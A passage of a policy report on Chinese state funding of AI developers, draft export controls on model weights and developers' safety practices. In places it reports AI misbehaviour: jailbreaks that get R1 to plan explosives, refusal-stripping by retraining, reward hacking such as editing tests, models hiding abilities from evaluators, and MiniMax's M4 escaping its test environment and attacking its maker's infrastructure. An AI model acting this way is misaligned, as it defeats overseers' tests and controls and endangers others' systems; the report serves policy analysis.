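| Chip fund, third phase | May 2024 | 344 billion yuan | Finance ministry, large state banks and other state investors | Semiconductors |
| National AI fund | January 2025 | 60 billion yuan | The chip fund's third phase | AI companies and their suppliers |
| National Venture Capital Guidance Fund | December 2025 | 100 billion yuan from the central government | Special government bonds | Young technology companies |
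| Shanghai's AI fund | July 2024 | About 22.5 billion yuan | City-owned companies | AI |
| Beijing's AI fund | Late 2023 | 10 billion yuan | City government | AI models, chips and applications |
| Hangzhou's group of funds | 2023 | Target of 300 billion yuan | City-owned companies and outside investors | Technology and manufacturing |

*Evaluating China's AI ambitions under the 15th Five Year Plan* (Gruzer, 2026) explains that the National Venture Capital Guidance Fund aims to attract roughly 1 trillion yuan over 20 years, though commentators often describe it as a 1 trillion yuan fund. It has little to offer a frontier developer. At its launch, officials said it would mainly back companies worth less than 500 million yuan, with at most 50 million yuan for each. DeepSeek is worth more than a thousand times that limit. The fund could matter more for start-ups that sell safety testing or monitoring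 tools, if it backed any.

The national AI fund invests in frontier developers, but officials disclose little about it. On 19 October 2026 Wei Wei, who heads MIIT's science and technology department, said the fund had backed a batch of good projects. 战投观察's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026) points out that Wei named neither the companies nor the sums. Information about the fund's stake in DeepSeek comes from press reports.

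### How much of DeepSeek the state owns

DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan in June 2026 and 105.5 billion in October. State investors supplied 2% of the first round and about 27% of the second, according to figures from The Information cited in 东方财富网's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). Across both rounds their share was about 19%.

The state's share of the company is far smaller than these shares of the money raised. Almost all the second-round money went into a holding partnership that owns 17.265% of DeepSeek. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) lists what each of the 31 new partners contributed, which makes it possible to estimate the stakes of the main state-backed investors.

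| Investor | Share of the partnership | Approximate share of DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 7.65% | 1.3% |
| CITIC Securities | 7.65% | 1.3% |
| Fund linked to China Life | 4.78% | 0.8% |
| China Telecom | 2.87% | 0.5% |
| CICC, an investment bank, through two vehicles | 1.91% | 0.3% |
| National AI fund | None | 0.4% |

Together these come to just under 5%. Graylin's description of DeepSeek as partly state-owned is correct, but the state is a small shareholder.

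*DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reports that investors in the partnership for DeepSeek's second funding round have no voting rights. A company that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, almost wholly owns runs the partnership, which leaves him in control (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek千亿融资落地*). First-round investors accepted similar terms and also agreed to keep their shares for five years unless DeepSeek went public sooner.

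The national AI fund was the only investor in the first round that didn't go through Liang's partnership. It put in about 980 million yuan directly, so it presumably kept its votes. It reportedly added 1 billion yuan in October, probably also by buying shares directly, since it isn't among the 31 partners and their contributions add up to about 1 billion yuan less than the reported total for the round.

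The state may value direct ownership for reasons unrelated to safety. According to 杨, one other state investor stayed out of the second round because its rules barred it from investing through such a structure. With 0.4% of the vote, the fund can't force DeepSeek to run a safety test. Its stake could give it formal standing to ask questions and a shareholder's legal right to see company accounts, but the accounts wouldn't show whether a model can help make a weapon.

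杨 reports that some of the investors asked for better terms through their fund managers and learned that almost nothing was negotiable. DeepSeek vetted the investors, rejected at least one that several fund managers wanted to bring in, and gave participants few documents about itself. Investors with so little bargaining power would have struggled to insist on seeing the results of dangerous-capability tests.

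More information may soon become public. As a private company, DeepSeek has no routine duty to disclose it, but the company reportedly plans to file for a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market at the end of 2026. A prospectus would have to describe its main shareholders, any special rights they hold and the regulatory risks it faces.

### Other developers

A technology fund linked to China's national social security fund became a shareholder in Moonshot in July 2026, according to company records described in 鞭牛士Bianews's *多只国资基金等入股月之暗面* (2026). 华夏时报's *全明星股东阵营！国家队集中入股，Kimi目标估值飙升至超3300亿* (2026) describes the investment as part of a wider move by the "national team", a common name for state-backed investors.

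Moonshot needed permission to list in Hong Kong, not money from state-backed investors. Its funding round that month raised more than $3.5 billion, over three times its target, according to *月之暗面资本化进程提速* (Li Yutong, 2026). But regulators might object to the offshore entity through which it had raised dollars from foreign investors. *消息称月之暗面将完成Pre-IPO融资，正调整公司架构* (杨, 2026) cites an August Financial Times report that Moonshot was changing its structure and bringing in important state-backed investors in the hope of winning approval.

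Any caution Moonshot shows therefore can't be attributed to its new shareholders. If the company becomes more careful in the next year, the listing process would be at least as likely an explanation, since it gives Moonshot a strong reason to avoid trouble with any regulator.

Zhipu has taken the most money from cities. In March 2025 alone, state-owned investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu agreed to invest a total of about 1.8 billion yuan, and Beijing's AI fund has also invested. The cities wanted Zhipu to support their local economies. MiniMax relied more on private companies, including Alibaba and Tencent. Both Zhipu and MiniMax are listed, so they have to publish accounts that include their government grants, which makes their public funding easier to follow than DeepSeek's.

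ByteDance is the best evidence that a small state stake can carry real power. In 2021, an entity whose owners include a state internet fund backed by the CAC bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary. It gained the right to appoint one of the three directors and chose someone who had worked at the CAC. State investors hold a share of DeepSeek nearly five times as large but have no reported board seat, which shows that the rights attached to a stake matter more than its size.

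The ByteDance stake was also about *anquan*, in the sense that matters most to the CAC. It covers the company's Chinese news and video business, where the state's main concern is content. A director with that background could question what the chatbot Doubao tells users about Taiwan. Nothing about the arrangement suggests that the director would ask about biological weapons, although the government could use the seat for that purpose.

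### The conditions that do exist

The state attaches firm conditions to AI money when it cares about the result. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Some projects had to remove foreign chips they had already installed. This required no new law, and a similar instruction could make publicly funded data centres ask customers for safety tests before large training runs.

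Cities also subsidise computing directly, some with vouchers that cover part of a company's data centre bill. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan in vouchers in July 2025, along with 300 million for using models and 100 million for buying training data. According to Graylin and colleagues, local governments also offer office space, some computing and telecoms resources, and meetings with city leaders, and companies often value the meetings most.

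The closest that local subsidies come to a safety condition is a bonus that several cities and districts pay to companies whose models complete the CAC's filing procedure. This rewards developers for passing the content tests, but it adds little pressure because companies that serve the public have to file anyway. It adds no pressure to address frontier risks, which the tests hardly cover.

Subsidies for domestic computing also give the state limited influence over the most capable models. Graylin reports that frontier training still depends largely on Nvidia's advanced chips, which Chinese labs access through partners abroad. Any terms a city sets for a data centre it helps fund would not cover a training run in Southeast Asia.

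### What the state pays for safety research

The state also funds safety work directly, mostly through research institutes. The largest is probably the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, whose AI45 programme covers trustworthy AI, interpretability and the safety of robots and scientific AI. In Beijing, Zeng Yi's Institute of AI Safety and Governance works on autonomous agents and on catastrophic and existential risks. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance works on evaluation standards and international cooperation.

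The National Natural Science Foundation of China, the main public funder of basic research, has supported work on the alignment and evaluation of generative AI since 2023. These grants go mainly to universities, so they can produce methods and trained researchers without changing what any developer does before a release.

Total state spending on AI safety is hard to estimate. The Shanghai laboratory builds its own large models and has commercial activities, so most of its budget may have nothing to do with safety. China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing organisations, so its costs are spread across their budgets. A university project on making models reliable could count as safety research or ordinary engineering.

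In 2023 Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, and several other Chinese researchers joined foreign colleagues in calling on governments and companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. China almost certainly spends far less than that, as does every other country with a large AI industry. Even a tenth of the national AI fund would be 6 billion yuan, enough to transform a field of a few institutes and university groups.

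Public money could make the most difference in safety research. DeepSeek can replace a state investor within days, but an institute studying loss of control has few customers besides the state. Private investors have little reason to pay for research whose benefits go to everyone.

### Do state funds favour speed?

DeepSeek's second funding round was meant to pay for model training, computing and hiring, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026). The plan includes a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Nobody reported a sum set aside for safety, although some of the new staff and computing could go to it.

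Local officials also have reasons to favour growth. Graylin and colleagues say regional leaders are consistently judged on four measures: jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability. Safety could count under social stability, but mainly when AI leads to scandals, layoffs or political content. A model that could help someone build a weapon would not lower any of the four measures until someone used it for that purpose.

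But private investors were already funding rapid development. State money was only 2% of DeepSeek's first round, and private demand for the second was so strong that the company could turn investors away. Moonshot closed its July round early because it had raised so much. Without state investors, both companies would probably have trained much the same models at about the same pace. State money may have mattered more for Zhipu in early 2025, when the sums were smaller and fewer investors were competing to invest.

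Public funds can also wait longer for returns than private ones. A fund with a 20-year life doesn't need a developer to release a model this quarter. But DeepSeek's protection from impatient investors comes from Liang's control and the five-year lock-up, which apply to private shareholders too.

### Do state shareholders make companies more careful?

There are reasons to expect state money to come with safety conditions. A state shareholder's managers may face criticism if a company it has invested in causes a public disaster. The shareholder also has a financial interest in compliance, because it loses money if the CAC suspends the company's service. China Mobile and China Telecom sell cloud services, so they could demand reliable models as customers, whether or not they have a shareholder vote.

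There is little evidence that state money comes with safety conditions, except on content. The state can use a shareholding to watch a company from the inside, as its director at ByteDance shows. At DeepSeek, though, most state investors have no votes, the national AI fund's stake is tiny, and the company gave investors few documents. Any influence state investors have there comes mostly from their standing with the government, which can already reach DeepSeek through regulators.

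State ownership might even make regulators more lenient. Graylin says DeepSeek's valuation rests partly on the expectation that the state will support its long-term success. Officials who have invested in a national champion and praised it in public may hesitate to delay its next model over a worrying test result. This problem is familiar from state-owned companies in other industries. No case is known in Chinese AI, perhaps because no regulator is testing for such results yet.

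If foreign customers distrust a developer because it has state shareholders, the developer might publish more safety tests to win them back, or it might give up on them and concentrate on China, where buyers ask for less.

### Money, licences and chips

Licensing constrains developers much more than investment does, because a developer can refuse an investor's terms and find another investor, but it has no alternative to the CAC. Moonshot's search for state shareholders supports this, since the company was apparently accepting state owners only because it needed an approval.

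Chips are also scarcer than money. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026) reports that DeepSeek first took outside investment partly to pay for computing capacity. The company then doubled the target for its second round, in part because the prices of Nvidia's best chips kept rising.

Several people at Chinese labs told Graylin that American chip controls make AI less safe, because labs short of computing have less of it for tests and are more likely to cut corners. They have an obvious interest in saying so. Testing a finished model usually takes a small fraction of the computing used to train it, so a lab that cared about the results could nearly always run some tests. The argument is stronger for work that needs more computing, such as long trials of agents or retraining a model to see whether its safeguards survive.

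If the Chinese government wanted to make developers test for frontier risks without waiting for a law, control over chip supply would give it more leverage than owning shares. The national AI fund's roughly 2 billion yuan is just over 1% of what DeepSeek raised in 2026, and the company could have managed without it. Advanced Chinese chips are harder to replace. Paul Triolo expects the government to work with Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC on allocating new production capacity (Graylin and colleagues). Officials could give priority to labs that share test results. That would matter most to Zhipu, which already trains on Huawei's chips, and least to Moonshot as long as it can use Nvidia's chips abroad.

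## How does the state steer the release of model weights?

The state can refuse a developer a filing number or delay its access to chips, but it loses much of that influence once the developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can't suspend copies on servers abroad. Filing covers services offered to the Chinese public, so publishing weights probably doesn't require it. In October 2026 two ministries proposed export controls that would cover advanced models, but their proposal would make publishing the weights one of the easiest ways to send a model abroad.

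### What changes when the weights are public

A developer's filters and monitoring staff cover only the chatbot service it runs itself, so a downloaded model has no safeguards except the refusals the developer trained into it. A user can weaken those refusals by training the model further on examples of it answering requests it would normally refuse. This takes far less computing power than the original training because the model already has the knowledge.

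The developer can't recall the downloaded copies either. If it learns in March that a model it published in January can break into hospital networks, it can fix its own service and release a safer version, but the January files will still work. Tests before release may miss such an ability, since version 3.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework describes models that hid their abilities from evaluators. TC260 also warned in the framework's first version that a flaw in a foundation model can pass to the models that other companies build on it.

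However, outsiders can examine an open model. Yuyuan Tantian's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an account run by the state broadcaster, argues that training a top model can take tens of thousands of chips, while testing one takes far fewer. Research institutes and governments that could not build such a model can therefore check it and reproduce safety problems. They usually see only the finished model, though. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that developers seldom publish their training data and code with the weights.

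Outside inspection works best for problems that users can fix or avoid, such as a backdoor or a political bias. It helps much less with dangerous abilities, because by the time a researcher discovers that a published model can write working attacks, attackers already have the model.

### Why the state likes open models

China's plans promote openness. AI Plus supports open-source communities and encourages universities to count open-source contributions towards students' credits and staff assessments. The 15th Five-Year Plan also favours open-source AI, and the government's 2026 work report praised China's open-source models.

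The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, attributes this support largely to China's shortage of computing hardware. China cannot match the United States in chips, so it releases models for developers around the world to improve, which partly offsets American chip controls. Open weights can also help Chinese chipmakers compete with Nvidia, whose CUDA software most AI developers are used to. A chipmaker such as Huawei can adapt a published model to its own hardware without waiting for the model's developer.

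None of this obliges a company to publish, and Alibaba and ByteDance both keep some models closed, apparently without penalty.

By July 2026 officials were reconsidering the open release of the most advanced models. The Ministry of Commerce talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign users' downloads of model weights while still letting them use the models online, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that the talks included unreleased models. RANE (2026) reports that officials also discussed making the theft or leak of Chinese model technology an offence under the National Security Law.

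### GLM-5.3 and a two-week delay

Zhipu, one of the companies in those talks, released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but did not publish the weights until two weeks later. The company said that the model's cyber abilities had advanced faster than expected during post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, found GLM-5.3 the most capable at cyber tasks of the open-weight models it evaluated, and about four months behind the American frontier. It also reports that Anthropic ran 410 attempts at a test of exploiting software flaws, in which GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times and Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview 56 times.

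A staged release can do some good. While a model is available only through the developer's service, the developer can watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong, and defenders can use it to find flaws in their own software before attackers can run it unsupervised. But two weeks is very little time for this. Large organisations often take months to install security updates, so the delay does not protect a hospital that has not fixed a flaw by the end of August.

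No published Chinese rule required Zhipu to wait. The July talks may have made the company more careful, or it may have acted on its own test results. Either way, the talks did not stop it from publishing the weights of a model that scored nearly the same as an American developer's on a test of cyberattack skills.

### What the ministries proposed in October

The Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48 on 16 October, proposing to add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of controlled technology exports. Of these, 23 are in AI and the rest are in biomedicine and solar power. The AI entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

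The catalogue has two lists. According to CSET, companies may never export technologies on the prohibited list, while exports of those on the much longer restricted list go through a review that other laws describe. Of the 40 new entries, 14 would be prohibited and 26 restricted.

A large model would be restricted if it met any one of three tests, according to South Reviews' *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), an article in a Guangzhou magazine:

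- its training took at least 10^26 computing operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its abilities rank in the world's top ten.

A model of any size can also be controlled because of its training data. Chinese law has categories for "important" data and, above that, "core" data, which bears most directly on national security. A model trained on important data and offered as a service would be restricted, and one trained on core data would be prohibited.

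The tests for agents are based on performance. For example, South Reviews lists planning technology that can break a task into at least 20 steps with set levels of accuracy, and systems that coordinate at least 60 agents at once. Agent technology above the performance limits would move to the prohibited list if it was mainly used in critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

Two entries directly concern cyberattacks. The ministries would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities. In Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), the commerce ministry's spokesperson says that technologies such as malicious-code generation could endanger both China and humanity in the hands of non-state groups or hostile organisations. The spokesperson also uses the familiar phrase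 about keeping AI under human control.

How the ministries would treat a restricted model depends on how it reaches foreign users.

| Route abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Online use through an API, app, website or software service | Not a technology export |
| A light version that runs on the user's own device | Not a technology export |
| Weights already public | Outside the controls |
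| New publication of weights | Automatic licence |
| Installation on the developer's own cloud abroad | Licence, automatic where the risk is manageable |
| Installation on a foreign customer's servers | Licence |

An automatic licence is close to a notification. The ministry's phrase for it means roughly that a company can export as soon as it reports. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) mentions this exception in its opening summary, next to the 2-trillion-parameter limit. The exception makes the controls much weaker than foreign talk of an "AI ban" suggests.

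The draft also gives developers who are undecided about opening a model a small, odd incentive to do so. Suppose a German carmaker wants to run a restricted Chinese model in its own data centre. The developer can apply for an ordinary licence and wait, or it can publish the weights under an automatic licence, and the carmaker can then download them like everyone else.

### Three tests on two models

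Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro are open-weight models near the top of the Chinese field. South Reviews gives enough information to apply some of the tests.

| Test | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10^26 training operations | No figure given | No figure given |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Yes | No, 1.6 trillion |
| In the world's top ten | Not stated | Yes |
| Result | Restricted technology | Restricted technology |

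Each model meets at least one test, so the missing figures don't change the result. In practice, neither would face much restriction, because their weights are already public. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also exceeds 2 trillion parameters but is closed, so Baidu would need a licence to install it on a foreign customer's servers.

The computing test is probably harder to meet than the parameter test. A common estimate of training operations multiplies six by the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a fragment of text) and by the number of tokens in training. Many large models use only a small part of their parameters for each token. A hypothetical model with 2.5 trillion parameters that uses 60 billion per token and trains on 40 trillion tokens would need 6 × (6 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^13), or about 1.4 × 10^25 operations. That is about a seventh of the limit, although the model easily passes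 the parameter test.

The ranking test is the strangest of the three. Neither South Reviews nor Yuyuan Tantian specifies whose ranking counts or on what date. A model could also leave the top ten because competitors improved, without becoming any less dangerous. Such a test makes sense for protecting a commercial lead, and it fits the ministry's promise to remove technologies that are no longer advanced, made in answers that CCTV News (2026) published in full, but it makes little sense for keeping dangerous abilities away from attackers. A small model built for cyberattacks might meet none of the three tests.

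The two cyber entries determine whether the ministries could still control such a model. If "malicious code generation technology" means a purpose-built attack tool, the entry will hardly affect frontier developers. If it includes any general model that writes working attacks well, publishing a successor to GLM-5.3 could be illegal, because automatic licences are for restricted technologies, not prohibited ones. The ministry's public explanations don't settle which meaning applies, although this definition matters more for safety than any other in the draft.

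### The part that already binds

The bans, licences and numerical tests are still in draft. The ministries took comments until 15 November and must publish a final catalogue before these rules have legal force. The previous revision, on battery technology, took just over six months from the proposal in January 2025 to the final text in July. At that pace the AI entries would become final around the end of April 2027.

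Since 16 October, companies have had to register on a commerce ministry website before they export any of the listed technologies. The requirement lasts until the new catalogue takes effect. It applies when a company sells technology to a foreign party, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign ownership or control. It also covers exports that were already under way on 16 October. Companies judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

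The company must state the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value. The announcement's list of required information does not include test results, so a developer could register a model without telling the ministry whether it had ever checked if the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The form also seems designed for a known buyer, which fits a private licence much better than a file that anyone can download.

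According to Yuyuan Tantian, DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered by 22 October and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. It did not name the models or specify which company did which. It was trying to rebut the idea that China was closing the door, so it had a reason to make the procedure look easy. Still, two registrations and releases within six days suggest that officials did not examine the technology in depth. They also suggest that at least one developer treated publishing weights as something to register, although the announcement doesn't explicitly mention releasing weights.

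### Safety, rivalry or something else?

The case that the controls serve safety rests mainly on the cyber entries. GLM-5.3 had just shown that a Chinese model could come close to an American one at exploiting software, and Chinese infrastructure runs on much the same software as everyone else's. A state that worries about foreign attackers has good reason not to supply them with tools. Leaving online use alone is also defensible on safety grounds, because a developer can monitor its own service and cut off an abusive customer. (The United States was stricter on this point in June, when the Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to RANE.)

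Most of the other entries seem meant to protect an industry. They include AI chip design and technology for linking more than 10,000 processors in one cluster, neither of which affects how likely a model is to obey a shutdown command. Analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) speak of preventing the outflow of core technologies, and South Reviews describes a new stage in which "technological sovereignty" comes first.

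South Reviews also traces the policy to a business deal. Manus, a start-up that developed its AI agent in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed that December to sell itself to Meta for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks. The National Development and Reform Commission prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and in August Manus announced that the deal was off. The concern was American ownership of the agent, which no one had suggested was dangerous. Registration now covers cases like this, in which a foreign company buys the owner of the technology.

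The generous treatment of open weights makes more sense as industrial policy than as a result of safety concerns or rivalry with American companies. China wants foreign developers to use and improve its models, but it wants to keep the companies, the chip designs and the unpublished know-how at home. A state that mainly feared misuse would be strictest about publication, since it gives a model to everyone, including attackers, and one that mainly wanted to stay ahead of American companies would not let them download its best models for free.

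The companies may have helped to get the exception. In July officials were discussing limits on foreign downloads, and in October they proposed automatic licences. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that the published draft reflected many of the companies' concerns. This suggests that developers had more influence over the draft than over the big decisions in TC260's standards, perhaps because the commerce ministry's job includes helping them sell abroad.

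The controls as drafted serve technological rivalry and industrial policy much more than safety. The cyber entries are the main exception, and their effect depends on a definition that the ministries have yet to explain. Biology gets even less attention. The ministries would ban the export of certain pathogen technologies, but in their explanation they don't mention AI models that could help someone misuse a pathogen.

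Beijing could later put this procedure to other uses. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is showing it could shut off the flow of open models, though it isn't doing so now. Beijing could also use the procedure for safety, by asking for the results of dangerous-capability tests before issuing an automatic licence. The commerce ministry may not have to wait for the final catalogue to start collecting information, because the October announcement lets it extend registration to other kinds of export by issuing a notice.

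## What safety work do Chinese developers do, and why?

No Chinese rule in force requires developers to check whether a new model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Until the summer of 2026, the leading companies published little to suggest that they checked voluntarily. Since August, at least five of them have announced measures against severe risks, such as removing hacking material from training data or paying an outsider to test a model. Most of these measures concern cyberattacks. The timing suggests that the companies were reacting to their models' new capabilities and to rules they expected.

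### How much they publish

The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The nine were the six main developers plus Tencent, Baidu and the start-up StepFun. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to 31 of the models. Only nine of those had their results published by launch day. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

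The percentage probably makes the companies look worse than they are. A developer such as Alibaba releases one model in many sizes and variants, and a single evaluation could reasonably cover the whole family. The count also starts in 2021, when few developers anywhere published such results. Companies also test privately, and must do so to file a chatbot with the CAC, but those results go only to officials. Still, the nine companies published safety results with only nine launches in more than five years, which is very few however launches are counted.

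### What they have signed

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had organised. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them, though MiniMax and another start-up, 01.AI, joined later. Signatories promised to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, to explain how they would keep their models below it, and not to develop or deploy any model they could not keep below it. They also agreed to publish a framework covering these promises by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

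Zhipu and MiniMax missed that deadline, as did several signatories elsewhere. Signing doesn't seem to predict much about whether a developer will publish a risk policy, since DeepSeek, which did not sign in Seoul, published one in late 2026.

An industry alliance led by CAICT released the Chinese counterpart in December 2024. The 17 original signatories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, made six commitments, which cover safety teams, safety testing, data security, infrastructure security, model transparency and frontier safety research.

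The alliance released a revised version in Shanghai in July 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) compares the two texts. The sixth commitment now covers "preventing safety and security risks in frontier fields" and closer assessment of how people might abuse AI in high-risk settings. But it doesn't define those frontier risks, and it drops the original's mention of agents and robots. (Within a year the CAC was proposing a mandatory standard on agents.) A new seventh commitment is to take part in international discussions of AI safety.

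Five companies joined when the commitments were revised: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the cybersecurity firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. None of them is a leading developer of frontier models. There is little evidence of follow-through. CAICT and the alliance launched a website that summarises 43 common practices for carrying out the commitments, but Concordia AI finds the summaries generic and not very informative about what any one company does.

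As Concordia AI describes them, the Chinese commitments contain nothing like the Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous. Signing them places little burden on a developer, and developers have good reason to stay on friendly terms with CAICT. In the same month as the revision, CAICT published risk ratings for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

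### A framework with thresholds

The most detailed Chinese guide to managing frontier risks is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which researchers at Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI released in July 2025 for companies that develop general-purpose models. Its stages are risk identification, threshold setting, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and internal governance.

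The framework covers seven areas:

- cyber offence;
- biological and chemical risks;
- persuasion and manipulation;
- AI that carries out AI research without adequate control;
- strategic deception and scheming;
- self-replication;
- collusion between AI systems.

In each area the framework sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, where the developer can release it as usual and keep monitoring it. If a model falls between the two lines, the developer should strengthen its safeguards and control who can use the model. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

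A developer might place a new model in the yellow zone if it gives beginners useful help with one difficult step in growing a pathogen, but not with the rest. The developer could then keep the weights private and offer the model only through its own service, with filters on biology questions. If the next model could guide a beginner through the whole process, the developer would have to stop. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework has no equivalent, because it doesn't tie a model's grade to a specific dangerous ability.

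It is not known whether any commercial developer applies the Shanghai framework. Several measures that companies took in 2026 resemble parts of it, but no company is known to have described its measures as applying the framework. The laboratory has used the framework to evaluate 18 leading models. It can also influence companies indirectly through its director, Zhou Bowen, who chairs the TC260 working group that writes AI safety standards. If a draft standard includes the framework's seven areas, developers will have to consider them.

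### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's best-known safety evaluation seems to owe a lot to peer review. The company's January 2025 paper on its R1 model had no section on safety testing, but the version Nature published that September did. Nature's news team reported that DeepSeek had added detail on safety in response to reviewers. DeepSeek rated the model's safety without the company's filtering system as moderate, roughly level with a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and as better with the system added.

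In the paper, DeepSeek acknowledged that a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's refusals, could lead R1 to produce plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning made such plans more workable. It also said that anyone could retrain the public model and weaken its protections. The higher rating therefore applies only to DeepSeek's own service.

DeepSeek has also worked on reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing the task. A coding agent that earns points when its program passes a set of tests might edit the tests, for example. For R1's reasoning tasks, DeepSeek scored answers with fixed rules, such as checking a maths answer or running the code, because the model could learn to exploit a neural network scorer. By October 2026 the company had moved on to reward hacking by agents, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered that month.

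This research matters for safety because an agent that has learned to cheat on tests may also cheat its evaluators. But a company that cared only about performance would do the same research. In the R1 paper, DeepSeek gave practical reasons, saying that reward hacking spoils training and that retraining the scorer takes extra resources.

DeepSeek's newest measures are harder to explain by performance. According to Thorbecke (2026), in the 1 December Bloomberg column *The AI arms race has a new front*, DeepSeek commissioned a third party to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control. Graylin had found in July that loss of control was largely absent from Chinese labs' priorities, so either DeepSeek changed its priorities within months or it was already an exception. V4 Pro's weights were public by October, and if the assessment came later, it could only influence the next model.

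Around the start of December, DeepSeek published a systemic risk management policy. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, describes the policy as a framework for assessing and reducing threats from increasingly powerful models, with stricter safety requirements for releasing the most advanced ones.

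The policy's name suggests that DeepSeek may have written it with EU law in mind. "Systemic risk" is the European Union's legal term for the severe risks of the most capable general-purpose models. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of such models have had to assess and reduce those risks since August 2025, even if they publish the weights, and the European Commission's power to enforce this dates from August 2026. But the phrase is also common in Chinese financial policy, so DeepSeek may have chosen it for other reasons. DeepSeek's planned stock market listing would also be a good reason to have a written policy.

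### Moonshot

On 24 October 2026 Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro and announced that it had deliberately made the model worse at hacking. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and from the environments in which the model practises tasks, while keeping its general coding skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these measures.

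The comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the filtering, which is modest. The filtered model fails 19% of the time instead of 9.5%, but it still does better than the previous Kimi model, so an attacker who downloads it gets a stronger tool than Moonshot offered in July.

Someone might also be able to undo the filtering. Maier (2026) infers in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model shares its base with Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. K3's weights are already public. If Maier is right, a skilled team could give either model the cyber practice that Moonshot left out, for far less than the cost of training a model from scratch.

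Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Because this limit is relative to what other companies have built, it would allow Moonshot to publish a model that can break into hospital networks if a more capable one already exists, and it loosens whenever an American developer advances that frontier.

The attention that K3 received in the summer is a more plausible influence on the curbs than the export controls that the commerce ministry proposed on 16 October. Those controls came too late, because Moonshot had to choose its training data well before a launch eight days later. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows that British and American government testers were examining K3's hacking skills between its launch on 16 July and the planned release of its weights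 by 27 July.

### Zhipu and MiniMax

Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 in August and released its weights two weeks later. It was the first of these companies to give a safety reason for holding back weights. That reason is more informative than the delay itself, because Moonshot had already planned an 11-day gap for K3, and a company can want such a gap simply to sell access before others can host the model.

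Zhipu's leadership has also spoken about risks that its customers would not notice. Thorbecke reports that co-founder Tang Jie recently said recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, will require international cooperation to keep all countries safe. The remark is weak evidence of what happens inside the company, but no regulator had asked for it.

MiniMax disclosed that, during testing and training, its new flagship model M4 was able to break published modern encryption schemes that nobody was known to have broken. M4 also found and patched many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used kinds of open-source software. It could combine several flaws to escape its test environment, gain higher privileges on outside machines and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. Ma reports that this last finding led the company to strengthen its internal systems.

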